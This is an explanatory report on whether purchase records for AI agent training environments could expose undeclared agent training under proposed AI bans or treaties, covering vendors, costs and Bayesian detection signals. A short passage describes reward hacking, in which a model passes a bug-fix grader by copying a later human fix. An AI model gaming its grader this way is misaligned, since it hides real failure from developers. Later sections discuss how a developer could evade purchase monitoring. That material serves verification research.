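# Can purchases of AI agent training environments and task data reveal undeclared agent training?

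## What are agent training environments, and why would anyone watch who buys them?

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated setting, such as a code repository, a copy of a website or an office program, in which an AI model attempts tasks and is trained on the scores it receives. AI developers use these environments to turn language models, which are first trained to predict text, into systems that can operate software and finish jobs. They build some environments in-house and buy others from data vendors, companies that sell environments, tasks, recordings of completed work or human judgements. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, say that making environments and tasks is a key bottleneck in improving the leading models. They describe a growing market that operates largely out of public view.

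Some proposals for regulating AI would halt development of the most capable systems. Others would allow only tool systems, which do bounded tasks that a person sets and checks, and would ban autonomous agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose and carry out their own actions. Under either kind of rule, a developer might keep training agents without declaring it. Environments exist mostly to teach models to act, so a record of who bought them might reveal this training. That depends on what the purchased environments are for, and on how often developers with nothing to hide buy the same ones.

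### How a model learns to act

A language model first learns from a very large body of general text. All training after that stage is called post-training, and this is when a developer gives the model practice at completing tasks from start to finish.

When a model is trained to fix a software bug, for example, the environment is a copy of a code repository, frozen at a version that contains the bug, together with an operating system and tools to read files, edit them and run programs. The task consists of an instruction (fix the bug so that the tests pass) and a grader, which is a program that scores the attempt. Here the grader runs the repository's tests. It checks that certain tests that failed before now pass, and that others that passed before still do, in case the model's fix broke something else. The model runs the tests, reads the error message, opens a file, changes a line, runs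 the tests again and stops. The recorded sequence of actions and results is called a trajectory. It scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

One attempt teaches little. The developer has the model try the same task many times and compares the scores. In GRPO, one of the algorithms in use, what counts is how far each attempt did better or worse than the average of its group:

advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of the group

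Suppose 2 attempts out of 64 succeed. The average score is about 0.03, so before the algorithm rescales the values, each success has an advantage of roughly +0.97 and each failure one of −0.03. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in the two successful trajectories more probable. After many rounds on many tasks, the model has learned behaviours that tend to complete tasks.

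A task that the model always fails or always passes is therefore useless for this purpose, because every advantage is zero. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. These two standards roughly agree, since a model that succeeds one time in 40 has about an 80% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks as its model improves.

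The other difficulty is that the model can cheat. In the repository example, it might look up a later version of the code and copy a human programmer's repair. The tests would pass and the score would be 1, but the model would have learned to search for answers. Practitioners call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said resistance to it was the most important mark of quality. A sound grader takes many rounds of checking, which is part of why a single task can sell for hundreds or thousands of dollars.

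Environments need not involve code. A vendor can copy the booking site Airbnb, with realistic listings, prices and filters, and ask the model to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in some city on given dates. The model receives a structured description of the page and responds with clicks and typed text, and the grader compares its final answer with the right one. A copied website or spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. Some people in the trade also call each single-task package an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection. Someone who judges the scale of a training effort by the number of environments on an invoice could therefore be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

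### One product, several uses

Besides reinforcement learning, a buyer can use an environment for supervised fine-tuning or benchmarking. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate chosen examples, in this case trajectories that solved the task. The developer doesn't need to compare attempts and can train on even one good trajectory, so the method is practical when good examples are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. In benchmarking, the developer runs the model through the tasks and records its score to measure what it can do, without changing its weights.

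Buyers mostly want environments for reinforcement learning. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for this use outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one. That ratio is one person's estimate from one firm, but the other interviews also suggest that reinforcement learning is the more common request. A founder said that developers trailing the leaders lean more towards fine-tuning, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up and fine-tuning examples are easy to add to an existing training mix.

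The distinction between training and benchmarking matters most when inferring a buyer's intentions from its purchases. Developers are teaching a model to act whether they fine-tune it on office trajectories or run reinforcement learning in an office environment. A buyer that only benchmarks is measuring what a model can do, and may be checking that it cannot act on its own. The seller may be unable to say which of these a customer is doing. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used the company's environments to generate model trajectories and how much for reinforcement learning, the founder thought the question would be pretty hard to answer.

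### The limits that someone might breach

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out one of the most detailed proposals in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that developers count to measure computing work. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, but exempt safe systems built for one application.

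This treaty's exemptions include self-driving cars, which shows that it restricts systems based on their generality and scale. A rule that allowed only tool systems might well prohibit self-driving cars, because they carry out their own actions over many steps. What counts as undeclared agent training therefore depends on which rule is in force.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. People who violate or circumvent either would face up to 20 years in prison. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places the bill among wider calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced work.

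Opponents argue that limits like these would give up valuable uses of AI and hand America's lead to China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology lobbyists have made this case in Congress. Others object to the enforcement, since a government that tracks chips, training runs and researchers gains powers it could abuse.

### What verification researchers propose to watch

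Supporters of a limit need a way to detect breaches, and a small research literature on verification tries to provide one. Most of it is about chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain that verifiable controls are easier to place on computing hardware than on data or algorithms because hardware is a physical asset. Later papers have kept this focus. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers agreements that rely on hardware governance, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by readiness. The second paper lists several of the mechanisms that a treaty would most need, such as proof of what a chip has trained, as still in research and development.

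*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of the other inputs. Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, starts from the premise that AI progress depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that a lasting halt would have to address all three. Tracking chips alone would miss a good deal. Scher cites an estimate that around half the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight top-end chips to develop, which is too few for any known method to detect reliably.

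Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, and he suggests that states use financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring. He also suggests that inspectors might review the training data used on declared chips, for instance to enforce a limit on AI-generated text, and that an agreement might cap the share of computer code in training data at 5%. As a non-proliferation measure, he says organisations should secure certain data, such as high-quality RL environments. None of the 28 mechanisms involves monitoring who buys such data.

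The earlier surveys leave the same gap. Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. They also list 15 supplementary mechanisms, including financial audits, which check whether an organisation's cash flows add up, and information from data-centre suppliers. Data vendors are not on the list, though a thorough audit would presumably find their invoices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using financial intelligence to track purchases of raw materials, chips and data-centre components. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) would similarly have banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) comes closest to covering environment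 purchases. It reviews 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and recommends a public database of open-source material on AI, including commercial announcements and leaked information. That database could include news of a large environment contract, but only if somebody had already published it.

The gap is more than an oversight, because Harack and colleagues' reason for preferring chips applies fully here: an environment is software, and software can be copied. Still, the same literature contains two arguments for examining purchases. One concerns timing. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are reliable and that appear before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. A developer has to obtain tasks before training on them, so a purchase could come to light before the training has had its effect.

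The other argument is that purchases create witnesses. Baker and colleagues point out that avoiding even a weak mechanism can expose a violator to a stronger one. In their example, a state that builds a data centre under water to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and that company's employees could talk. Buying from a data vendor similarly gives knowledge of the project to people outside the developer's own security, including the contractors who write the tasks.

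### How much a signal is worth

A detection signal is an observation that is more likely if a developer is secretly training agents than if it is not. A leaked contract for thousands of office-software tasks might be one. A false alarm is a signal that appears without any hidden training, and a miss is hidden training that produces no signal. The base rate is the share of monitored developers that are secretly training agents.

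The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if hidden training is under way ÷ probability of the same evidence if it is not

An investigator starts from prior odds, which reflect the base rate and whatever else is already known, and updates them by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), on software that detects AI-written essays, shows with an example how a good signal can still mislead. Out of 10,000 essays, about 100 are AI-written. The detector catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the human essays, or about 495. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. But the prior odds were 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 19 to 99, and a flagged essay has only a 16% chance of being AI-written.

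The same arithmetic applies to purchases, though the figures here are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. In this example, 1 developer in 20 is breaking a rule against agent training, and investigators would find a large purchase of environments in 60% of guilty cases and 10% of innocent ones. The likelihood ratio is 6, so finding a purchase raises the probability of a breach from 5% to 24%. If purchases for benchmarking or permitted products raised the innocent figure to 50%, the ratio would drop to 1.2, and the same discovery would raise the probability only to about 6%. Finding no purchase is also evidence. With the original 10%, its likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, which lowers the probability of a breach to about 2%. The more easily a guilty developer can do without vendors, the closer that probability is to 5%.

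So how often innocent developers buy environments matters at least as much as how often guilty ones do, and it depends heavily on the rule. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) makes this point about AI-written text, where evidence of machine drafting is decisive in a closed-book exam but weak evidence of anything in a marketing document. Where no rule restricts agents, developers buy environments openly and lawfully, so a purchase is no sign of wrongdoing. Under a strict ban with few exemptions, most innocent reasons to buy would disappear, and the same purchase would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

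Reports that share a source add less evidence than independent ones. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on false positives in science, shows that positive findings which share a source are correlated, so their combined weight soon stops growing. Five news stories that all rest on one leaked client list provide little more evidence than the list itself.

Under the European forensic guideline quoted in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024), an examiner who cannot assign a likelihood ratio, for example for lack of knowledge, cannot properly evaluate the findings. Intelligence analysts work to a looser standard, because for them a miss may do more harm than a false alarm. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which revisits the attack on Pearl Harbor, analysts update their beliefs as each signal arrives and issue alerts by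 weighing the harm from each kind of error. A 24% chance of a breach might be ample reason for an interview or an inspection, though a poor basis for a prison sentence. Scientists have not established the reliability of polygraphs as screening tools, but in Scher's view even a weak signal could be useful if it prompts further investigation.

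## Who sells this material, and are there few enough sellers to watch?

In late 2026, a handful of large data vendors and several dozen start-ups sell training environments. The large vendors take in hundreds of millions or billions of dollars a year, while most of the start-ups serve one to three developers. An investigator could watch the large vendors, but there are probably too many start-ups to watch, and a developer that wanted to hide its agent training could buy from them instead.

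### From labelling to simulated offices

The older business is data labelling. Workers mark the objects in a photograph, for example, or pick the better of two chatbot replies, and the developer trains a model on the results. Scale AI, founded in 2016, supplied training data to Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Its main rival was Surge AI, which started in 2020 and grew without outside investors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

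Demand began to change in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended this training to office work, where the material is harder to produce. To produce accounting tasks, for example, a vendor needs accountants to write them and a working copy of accounting software for the model to use. Barber and Denain found that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments as well. Until 2025, Snorkel AI sold software that helped customers label their own data. Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, reports that it now sells finished datasets, scoring criteria and simulated workstations.

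Mercor, which began in 2023 as a hiring tool, expanded further into environments in July 2026 by acquiring Deeptune, a New York start-up whose staff had copied hundreds of business applications in two years. Deeptune was already selling to leading AI developers and to Mercor itself, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). Mercor's experts write the tasks and graders, and the model works in Deeptune's software, so one company can now supply all three.

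Other companies make little except environments. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counted more than 35 of them in January. Mechanize focuses on software-engineering tasks, Fleet and several others copy workplace programs such as Slack and Salesforce, and Prime Intellect publishes open-source environments and runs an online hub for them. Almost all these companies were at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

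Software companies are a less obvious source. Salesforce, for example, knows its own product better than any vendor does. Barber and Denain think companies such as Benchling, which makes software for biologists, probably help AI developers create environments or tasks as part of wider partnerships. A list of data vendors would miss these arrangements.

### What the large vendors earn, and from whom

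Mercor's finances are unusually well known because reporters saw its internal documents. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (July 2026) reports that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or some $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie most AI products. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

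These figures don't show how much the developers spent on training agents, because they also include what developers paid for Mercor's experts to grade chatbot answers and test finished models. Gross revenue also includes the money that Mercor passes on to its contractors, about two-thirds of the total, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same report.

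The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later. (An annualised figure usually multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve, so for a company growing this fast it is much higher than the revenue earned in any actual year.) Surge is older, and its founder, Edwin Chen, still owns about 75% of it, according to Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*. Sacra estimates in *Surge AI* that about a dozen leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, account for most of Surge's growth.

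AfterQuery, a much younger company, supplied data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. It also works with Thinking Machines Lab, the legal AI company Legora and some Chinese developers, according to 智东西's *两个00后给英伟达供数据，估值215亿* (2026), which relays reporting by Forbes.

All these vendors are private, and revenue estimates for a single company can differ widely. OODA Loop, relaying Reuters, gives Scale's 2024 revenue as $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. The lower figure fits better with Heath (2026), *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, which reports that Scale had its best year ever in 2025 and reached an annual rate of about $1 billion. That could hardly have been a record if 2024 revenue had exceeded $1.4 billion.

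| Vendor | Revenue | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | about $3 billion annualised (October 2026, estimate) | $20 billion (November 2026) | Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion (2025) | up to $30 billion (in talks during 2025) | Moreau |
| Scale AI | about $1 billion annualised (2025) | nearly $29 billion (June 2025) | Heath; OODA Loop |
| Snorkel AI | $375 million annualised (September 2026) | $3.5 billion (September 2026) | Deutscher |
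| AfterQuery | several times $100 million, annualised (July 2026) | $3.2 billion (September 2026) | 智东西 |

The 91% figure means that Mercor would be in trouble if its largest customers left, which is how Hornstein, who co-wrote the original report, reads it in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*. Such numbers don't show whether AI developers depend on these companies, though 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, claims they do in a headline that describes Mercor as an outsourcing firm that can take OpenAI and Anthropic by the throat. To know whether OpenAI could manage without Mercor, we would need Mercor's share of OpenAI's purchases.

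Mercor expects to become less dependent on foundation-model makers. According to 茄子, the company forecasts that AI start-ups and large corporations will together bring in more revenue than the model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share will be below a third by 2030. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that Fortune 500 companies are already adopting its services, often to adapt an open model to their own business. If the forecast is right, an investigator with access to Mercor's books would have many more customers to sort through, most of them ordinary businesses.

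### What a purchase costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts of six to seven figures per quarter. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, and one founder said seven figures or more was common. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software-engineering task can cost as much as $20,000.

A copy of a website costs about $20,000. One interviewee mentioned figures around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal, which bars the vendor from selling the same material to others, costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Even so, Kourabi and Patel report that most of the specialist start-ups sell under exclusive contracts.

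These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, its product for operating a browser. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, so total spending by the largest buyers is not trivial.

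A smaller purchase would be very hard to spot in a large vendor's total revenue. A $1 million contract, which buys 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, would have been less than 0.2% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, so an investigator would need to see the individual contracts. The same contract might be most of the annual income of a start-up with two customers. The start-up's staff would almost certainly know about it, but the investigator would first have to know that the start-up existed.

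### Reasons to think a few sellers would be enough

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all buy from two of the large vendors, Mercor and Surge, so those vendors' records would show at least some of what three of the leading American developers buy.

Good tasks are also difficult to produce in quantity. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. For example, somebody has to catch any contractors who hand in tasks that a language model wrote. One founder said the big vendors are appealing because "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire for it. Mercor alone has more than five million people in its network, according to Foody. A developer that needed thousands of tasks across many professions within a few months would have good reason to use a company like this.

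Developers that buy openly also tend to use many vendors. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and that OpenAI uses fewer but spends more in total. At Google DeepMind, researchers on different teams arrange their own purchases. Each additional vendor could expose a secret project. As an illustration, if each vendor independently had a 20% chance of doing so, a developer with twelve vendors would face a 93% chance of exposure (1 − 0.8^12), compared with 20% for a developer with one. Real vendors aren't fully independent, since one developer's secrecy rules may bind all of them, but the buying habits of today's leading developers are still probably much easier to detect than those of a developer that is trying to hide.

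### How quickly sellers appear and buyers leave

New vendors can grow quickly. Two university students founded AfterQuery in February 2025. By April 2026, its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million and it claimed "every leading AI lab" as a customer, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI training data startup AfterQuery nabs $30M investment* (2026). It had about 30 employees in September. Investors also back vendors with few sales. Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reports that a Chinese competitor to Surge reached that valuation on $30 million of orders.

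Some buyers encourage new sellers to enter the market. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic is often the first customer of a new environment company and sometimes advises on how to build the product. They think it wants many interchangeable vendors to push prices down. A market like that has no small group of sellers that every buyer must go through.

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Other developers feared that Meta would learn what they were working on. Within days, Fortune reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and that Google planned to cut ties too. Google had intended to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. By January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, several developers had mostly stopped using Scale, and Surge, Mercor and others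 had taken over much of the work.

OpenAI had been winding down its work with Scale for six to twelve months before the Meta deal, according to AllMind AI's *Scale AI not 'winding down' following Meta deal*, so Meta's investment can't have been the only cause of the break. Scale's finance chief said in late 2025 that the company still worked with all the major AI labs, though he wouldn't discuss particular customers (Newsio, 2025). Both accounts could be true if the developers kept some small contracts. Scale has also been moving into other work, and expects its business of building AI applications for companies and governments to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

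Something similar happened to Mercor on a smaller scale. Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic stayed, and that Mercor's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. So a large developer can drop a leading vendor at short notice, and the vendor can still keep growing.

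The Scale episode is good evidence that an investigator could learn something from a vendor's records. Developers give their vendors unreleased model outputs, scoring criteria and hints of future plans. They thought this information revealing enough to leave Scale, one of their largest suppliers, once a rival owned half of it. But if a single vendor began sharing its records with a regulator, a developer with a secret project could leave just as quickly.

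### The comparison with chips

Advanced AI chips are the standard example of a chokepoint. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced type. A new competitor in chip manufacturing would need years of work and many billions of dollars, and governments would see its factories being built. By contrast, AfterQuery reached $100 million in annual revenue in little more than a year with a small staff.

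An even bigger difference from chips is that environments can be copied. A developer has to obtain every chip it uses, and each one takes up space and draws power. But once it buys an environment, it can run thousands of copies at once and keep it indefinitely. Kourabi and Patel note that developers buy a replica of a website once and reuse it for later models. A developer could therefore train agents for years on environments it bought legally before a ban, and a search of recent sales would miss those purchases. Prime Intellect's open-source environments may not involve a sale at all.

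Tasks need replacing sooner than the software they run in, because a model needs harder ones as it improves. If people write the new tasks, somebody has to find, pay and check more experts, whose time can't be copied as software can. This continuing need makes expert labor the closest thing in this market to a supply of chips. An investigator would probably learn more from who is hiring experts, and for what work, than from counting the environments a developer already owns.

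## Can a purchase for training autonomous agents be told apart from an ordinary one?

An investigator who sees one order for agent tasks can usually guess that the buyer means to train a model. It is much harder to show that the model is an autonomous agent or that the buyer had a duty to declare it. The guess about training relies on an estimate from one vendor's employee, who told Barber and Denain that there were ten or twenty requests for reinforcement learning for every request for a benchmark. If that ratio holds across the market, an order picked at random has a 91 to 95% chance of being for training.

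The founder who found customers' use hard to describe was unsure how much they ran reinforcement learning and how much they collected good trajectories to imitate. Both are training, so the doubt doesn't undercut this estimate. The bigger difficulty is that use can change after the sale. A buyer can test its model on a set of tasks in March and train on the same set in June, and the vendor may never find out.

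The seller's identity also doesn't show whether a purchase is for training, because some companies sell products for both training and evaluation. Surge AI's catalogue, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, offers training data, evaluations and RL environments. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* advertises both benchmarks and training environments for work in banking and consulting. A single environment can also serve both purposes. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes CoreCraft, Surge's simulation of the customer-support desk at an online computer-parts shop. Surge used it to find out where leading models fail, and also trained a model in it.

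An investigator who can read the order's specification might look at how many tasks there are, how long they are, how many programs and occupations they cover, how the vendor grades them and sets their difficulty, and whether anyone else may buy them.

### What the model has to do

Long tasks are the most obvious sign of agent training. Surge AI sells a training collection whose tasks generally take 25 to 40 or more rounds of tool use. By contrast, Mehta and colleagues cite a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. A company that claimed to be building a tool for filling in expense forms would have trouble explaining an order for forty-step tasks.

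A company that claimed to be testing models would not have this problem, because testers want the longest tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures dangerous capabilities in AI agents, put out an early request for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than 20. It later offered a bounty of $300 for each hour of professional work in a task, and had paid out over $100,000 before it closed the scheme to new submissions in November 2024. Agents spend an average of 11 hours on each task in the coding benchmark described in Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*.

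Any fixed cut-off would also soon be out of date. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that developers mostly don't yet train agents on work that takes over ten hours. He says vendors need to start building tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours.

The number of programs used together distinguishes buyers training autonomous agents more clearly from some ordinary buyers than from others. In Surge's collection, one attempt at a task might involve a web browser, a spreadsheet reader, a file system and a calendar. A company making an assistant for a single spreadsheet program has little use for that combination, but a company making a coding assistant needs several programs together because programmers move between an editor, a code host and a list of open jobs. Kourabi and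 Patel describe environments that join a browser, a code editor and the chat program Slack, so that a simulated colleague can ask for a change halfway through a task. Benchmark makers want the same combinations. *APEX–Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that Mercor built around work across applications, with tasks created by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers.

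The range of occupations an order covers may help show whether it is for training a general agent or a narrower product. According to Foody, the leading developers want to cover every kind of job that people do on a laptop, while Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, came to Mercor for lawyers. Ordinary companies buy even narrower material. Kourabi and Patel describe start-ups that train small models for large firms to do jobs such as closing support tickets or extracting figures from financial filings. An order that covered law, accounting, medicine and engineering would be difficult to pass off as material for such a product, but it could still be for a benchmark. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations.

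A narrow order is weak evidence that the buyer isn't training a general agent. Surge trained GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks set in one imaginary shop. The model's pass rate on 150 unseen CoreCraft tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved on three outside tests, by 4.5 points on making several tool calls at once, 7.4 on retail customer service and 6.8 on long tasks across many programs. A retailer could plausibly place the same order to improve its help desk, and would get a somewhat better general agent as well.

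*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), by contrast, reports that reinforcement learning in one setting often makes an agent worse in others. The results may differ because Surge's outside tests all involved using tools or serving customers, which is close to what CoreCraft teaches, while the other study used settings as different as a box-pushing puzzle and a mock web shop. If so, an order for environments that simulate narrow but realistic office work would still deserve an investigator's attention, and an order for puzzles would deserve much less.

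### Grading and difficulty

An order with no automatic grader is probably for a test or for supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning needs a grader that works without a person. Surge had its model try each CoreCraft task 16 times, so one pass through the training set required 16,000 scores, too many to pay experts to assign by hand. The GDPval test, by contrast, originally relied on experts to compare a model's work with a human professional's.

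The presence of an automatic grader is less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute ordered a simulated company network in which an AI agent would attempt a complete cyber-attack, according to a notice on the British government's procurement site (Contracts Finder, 2025). The £999,600 order covered the environment, the tasks, a worked solution to each, an automated grader and an estimate of how well people do. A developer training a hacking agent would order much the same package, apart from the human estimates. Yet the institute exists to test models for danger, so this is among the least suspicious purchases of such material.

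In the notice, the institute did bar its supplier from trying the tasks on any model that keeps logs, a condition that a trainer would have less reason to set. METR likewise told contributors to keep their tasks off the public web and away from AI services that might train on them. Testers need these precautions because a test loses its value once a model has trained on it. A developer can impose the same secrecy for commercial reasons, so the condition only modestly favours the explanation that the tasks were bought for testing.

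Difficulty is a better clue. *GenEnv* (2025) gives the reasoning in mathematical form. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, the expected strength of the learning signal (the squared size of the adjustment to the model's weights) is proportional to

*p* × (1 − *p*)

The training signal from each attempt is strongest when the model succeeds half the time. At a pass rate of 2%, it is about a thirteenth as strong, and at 0% or 100% there is none. A vendor therefore has to fit training tasks to one particular model. Foody says in the Sequoia Capital talk that Mercor runs the model it is trying to improve ten times on each task and checks that the scores make sense. Ideally, the model fails a task on a single try but solves it once or twice in 16.

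Benchmark makers also choose tasks by running models on them, but they want to compare many models and can keep tasks that no model solves. Agents fail almost every task in FrontierSWE, so it is a good test but, for now, poor training material. If a buyer gives a vendor access to one unreleased model, asks for tasks that the model solves some of the time, and returns for harder ones when the model improves, the buyer is very likely training that model. This pattern is probably the clearest sign of training in the specification.

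Better training methods are making it less clear whether a purchase is for training autonomous agents. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) includes 40 tasks that a model had failed in all 64 of its first attempts. The model solved 27 of them at least once in four tries after training with the standard GRPO algorithm, and 36 after training with a new variant.

Surge had a similar experience with a model that was too weak for its tasks. When an attempt counted only if it met every requirement, the model earned any reward on just 16.8% of the training tasks in four tries. With partial credit, that rose to 82.7%, and supervised fine-tuning beforehand also helped. So even if a buyer's model failed most of the tasks, an investigator can't safely conclude that the order was only for testing.

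### How many tasks, and on what terms

Training usually takes more tasks than testing. Halluminate's latest benchmark has 88 problems, APEX-Agents has 480, and SWE-bench, a well-known test of bug fixing, has 2,294. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Foody says some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor, far more than any benchmark maker needs. At the $2,000 apiece he mentions for legal tasks, that would cost $100 million a month.

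The trouble is at the lower end, where the ranges overlap. Surge's 1,000 CoreCraft training tasks would make an unremarkable benchmark.

Exclusivity is even less help in telling the two apart. A leading developer may want sole use of its tasks so that rivals don't learn the same skills, but a legal AI company has the same motive, and a tester wants sole use to keep the answers from leaking. Many hidden programmes might not ask for sole use. Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made sets that it sells to several customers, and Foody says the newer AI developers generally prefer these.

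Records of payment terms can be better evidence of training than the length or breadth of the tasks. Surge, for example, lets approved developers train on a full dataset, evaluate the resulting model and pay only if it has improved. A buyer that accepts this offer has in effect told the vendor that it is training a model. A developer that wanted to hide its training could pay the ordinary price instead.

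### How little a developer needs to buy

A purchase small enough to pass for a benchmark can still make a model noticeably better at acting on its own. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), a guide written with the makers of the training software SkyRL, describes one such case. Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, using only reinforcement learning on 1,928 ready-made tasks in consulting, investment banking and corporate law.

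Each task took place in an imaginary company with its own email, chat, and dozens of documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. The model had to find the information it needed and produce an answer, much as a junior employee would.

Mercor tested the model on the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents. They cover the same three professions and have the same form as the training tasks, but the two sets share no imaginary companies or instructions. The share the model solved in a single attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 tasks to 131.

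To check whether the model had only learned the quirks of Mercor's software, Mercor gave it a different set of tools, with which it worked entirely through code and files. Most of the improvement remained. The model also did better on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work that has little to do with law or banking, while its scores on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The training had apparently improved its ability to complete tasks, not just its knowledge of three professions.

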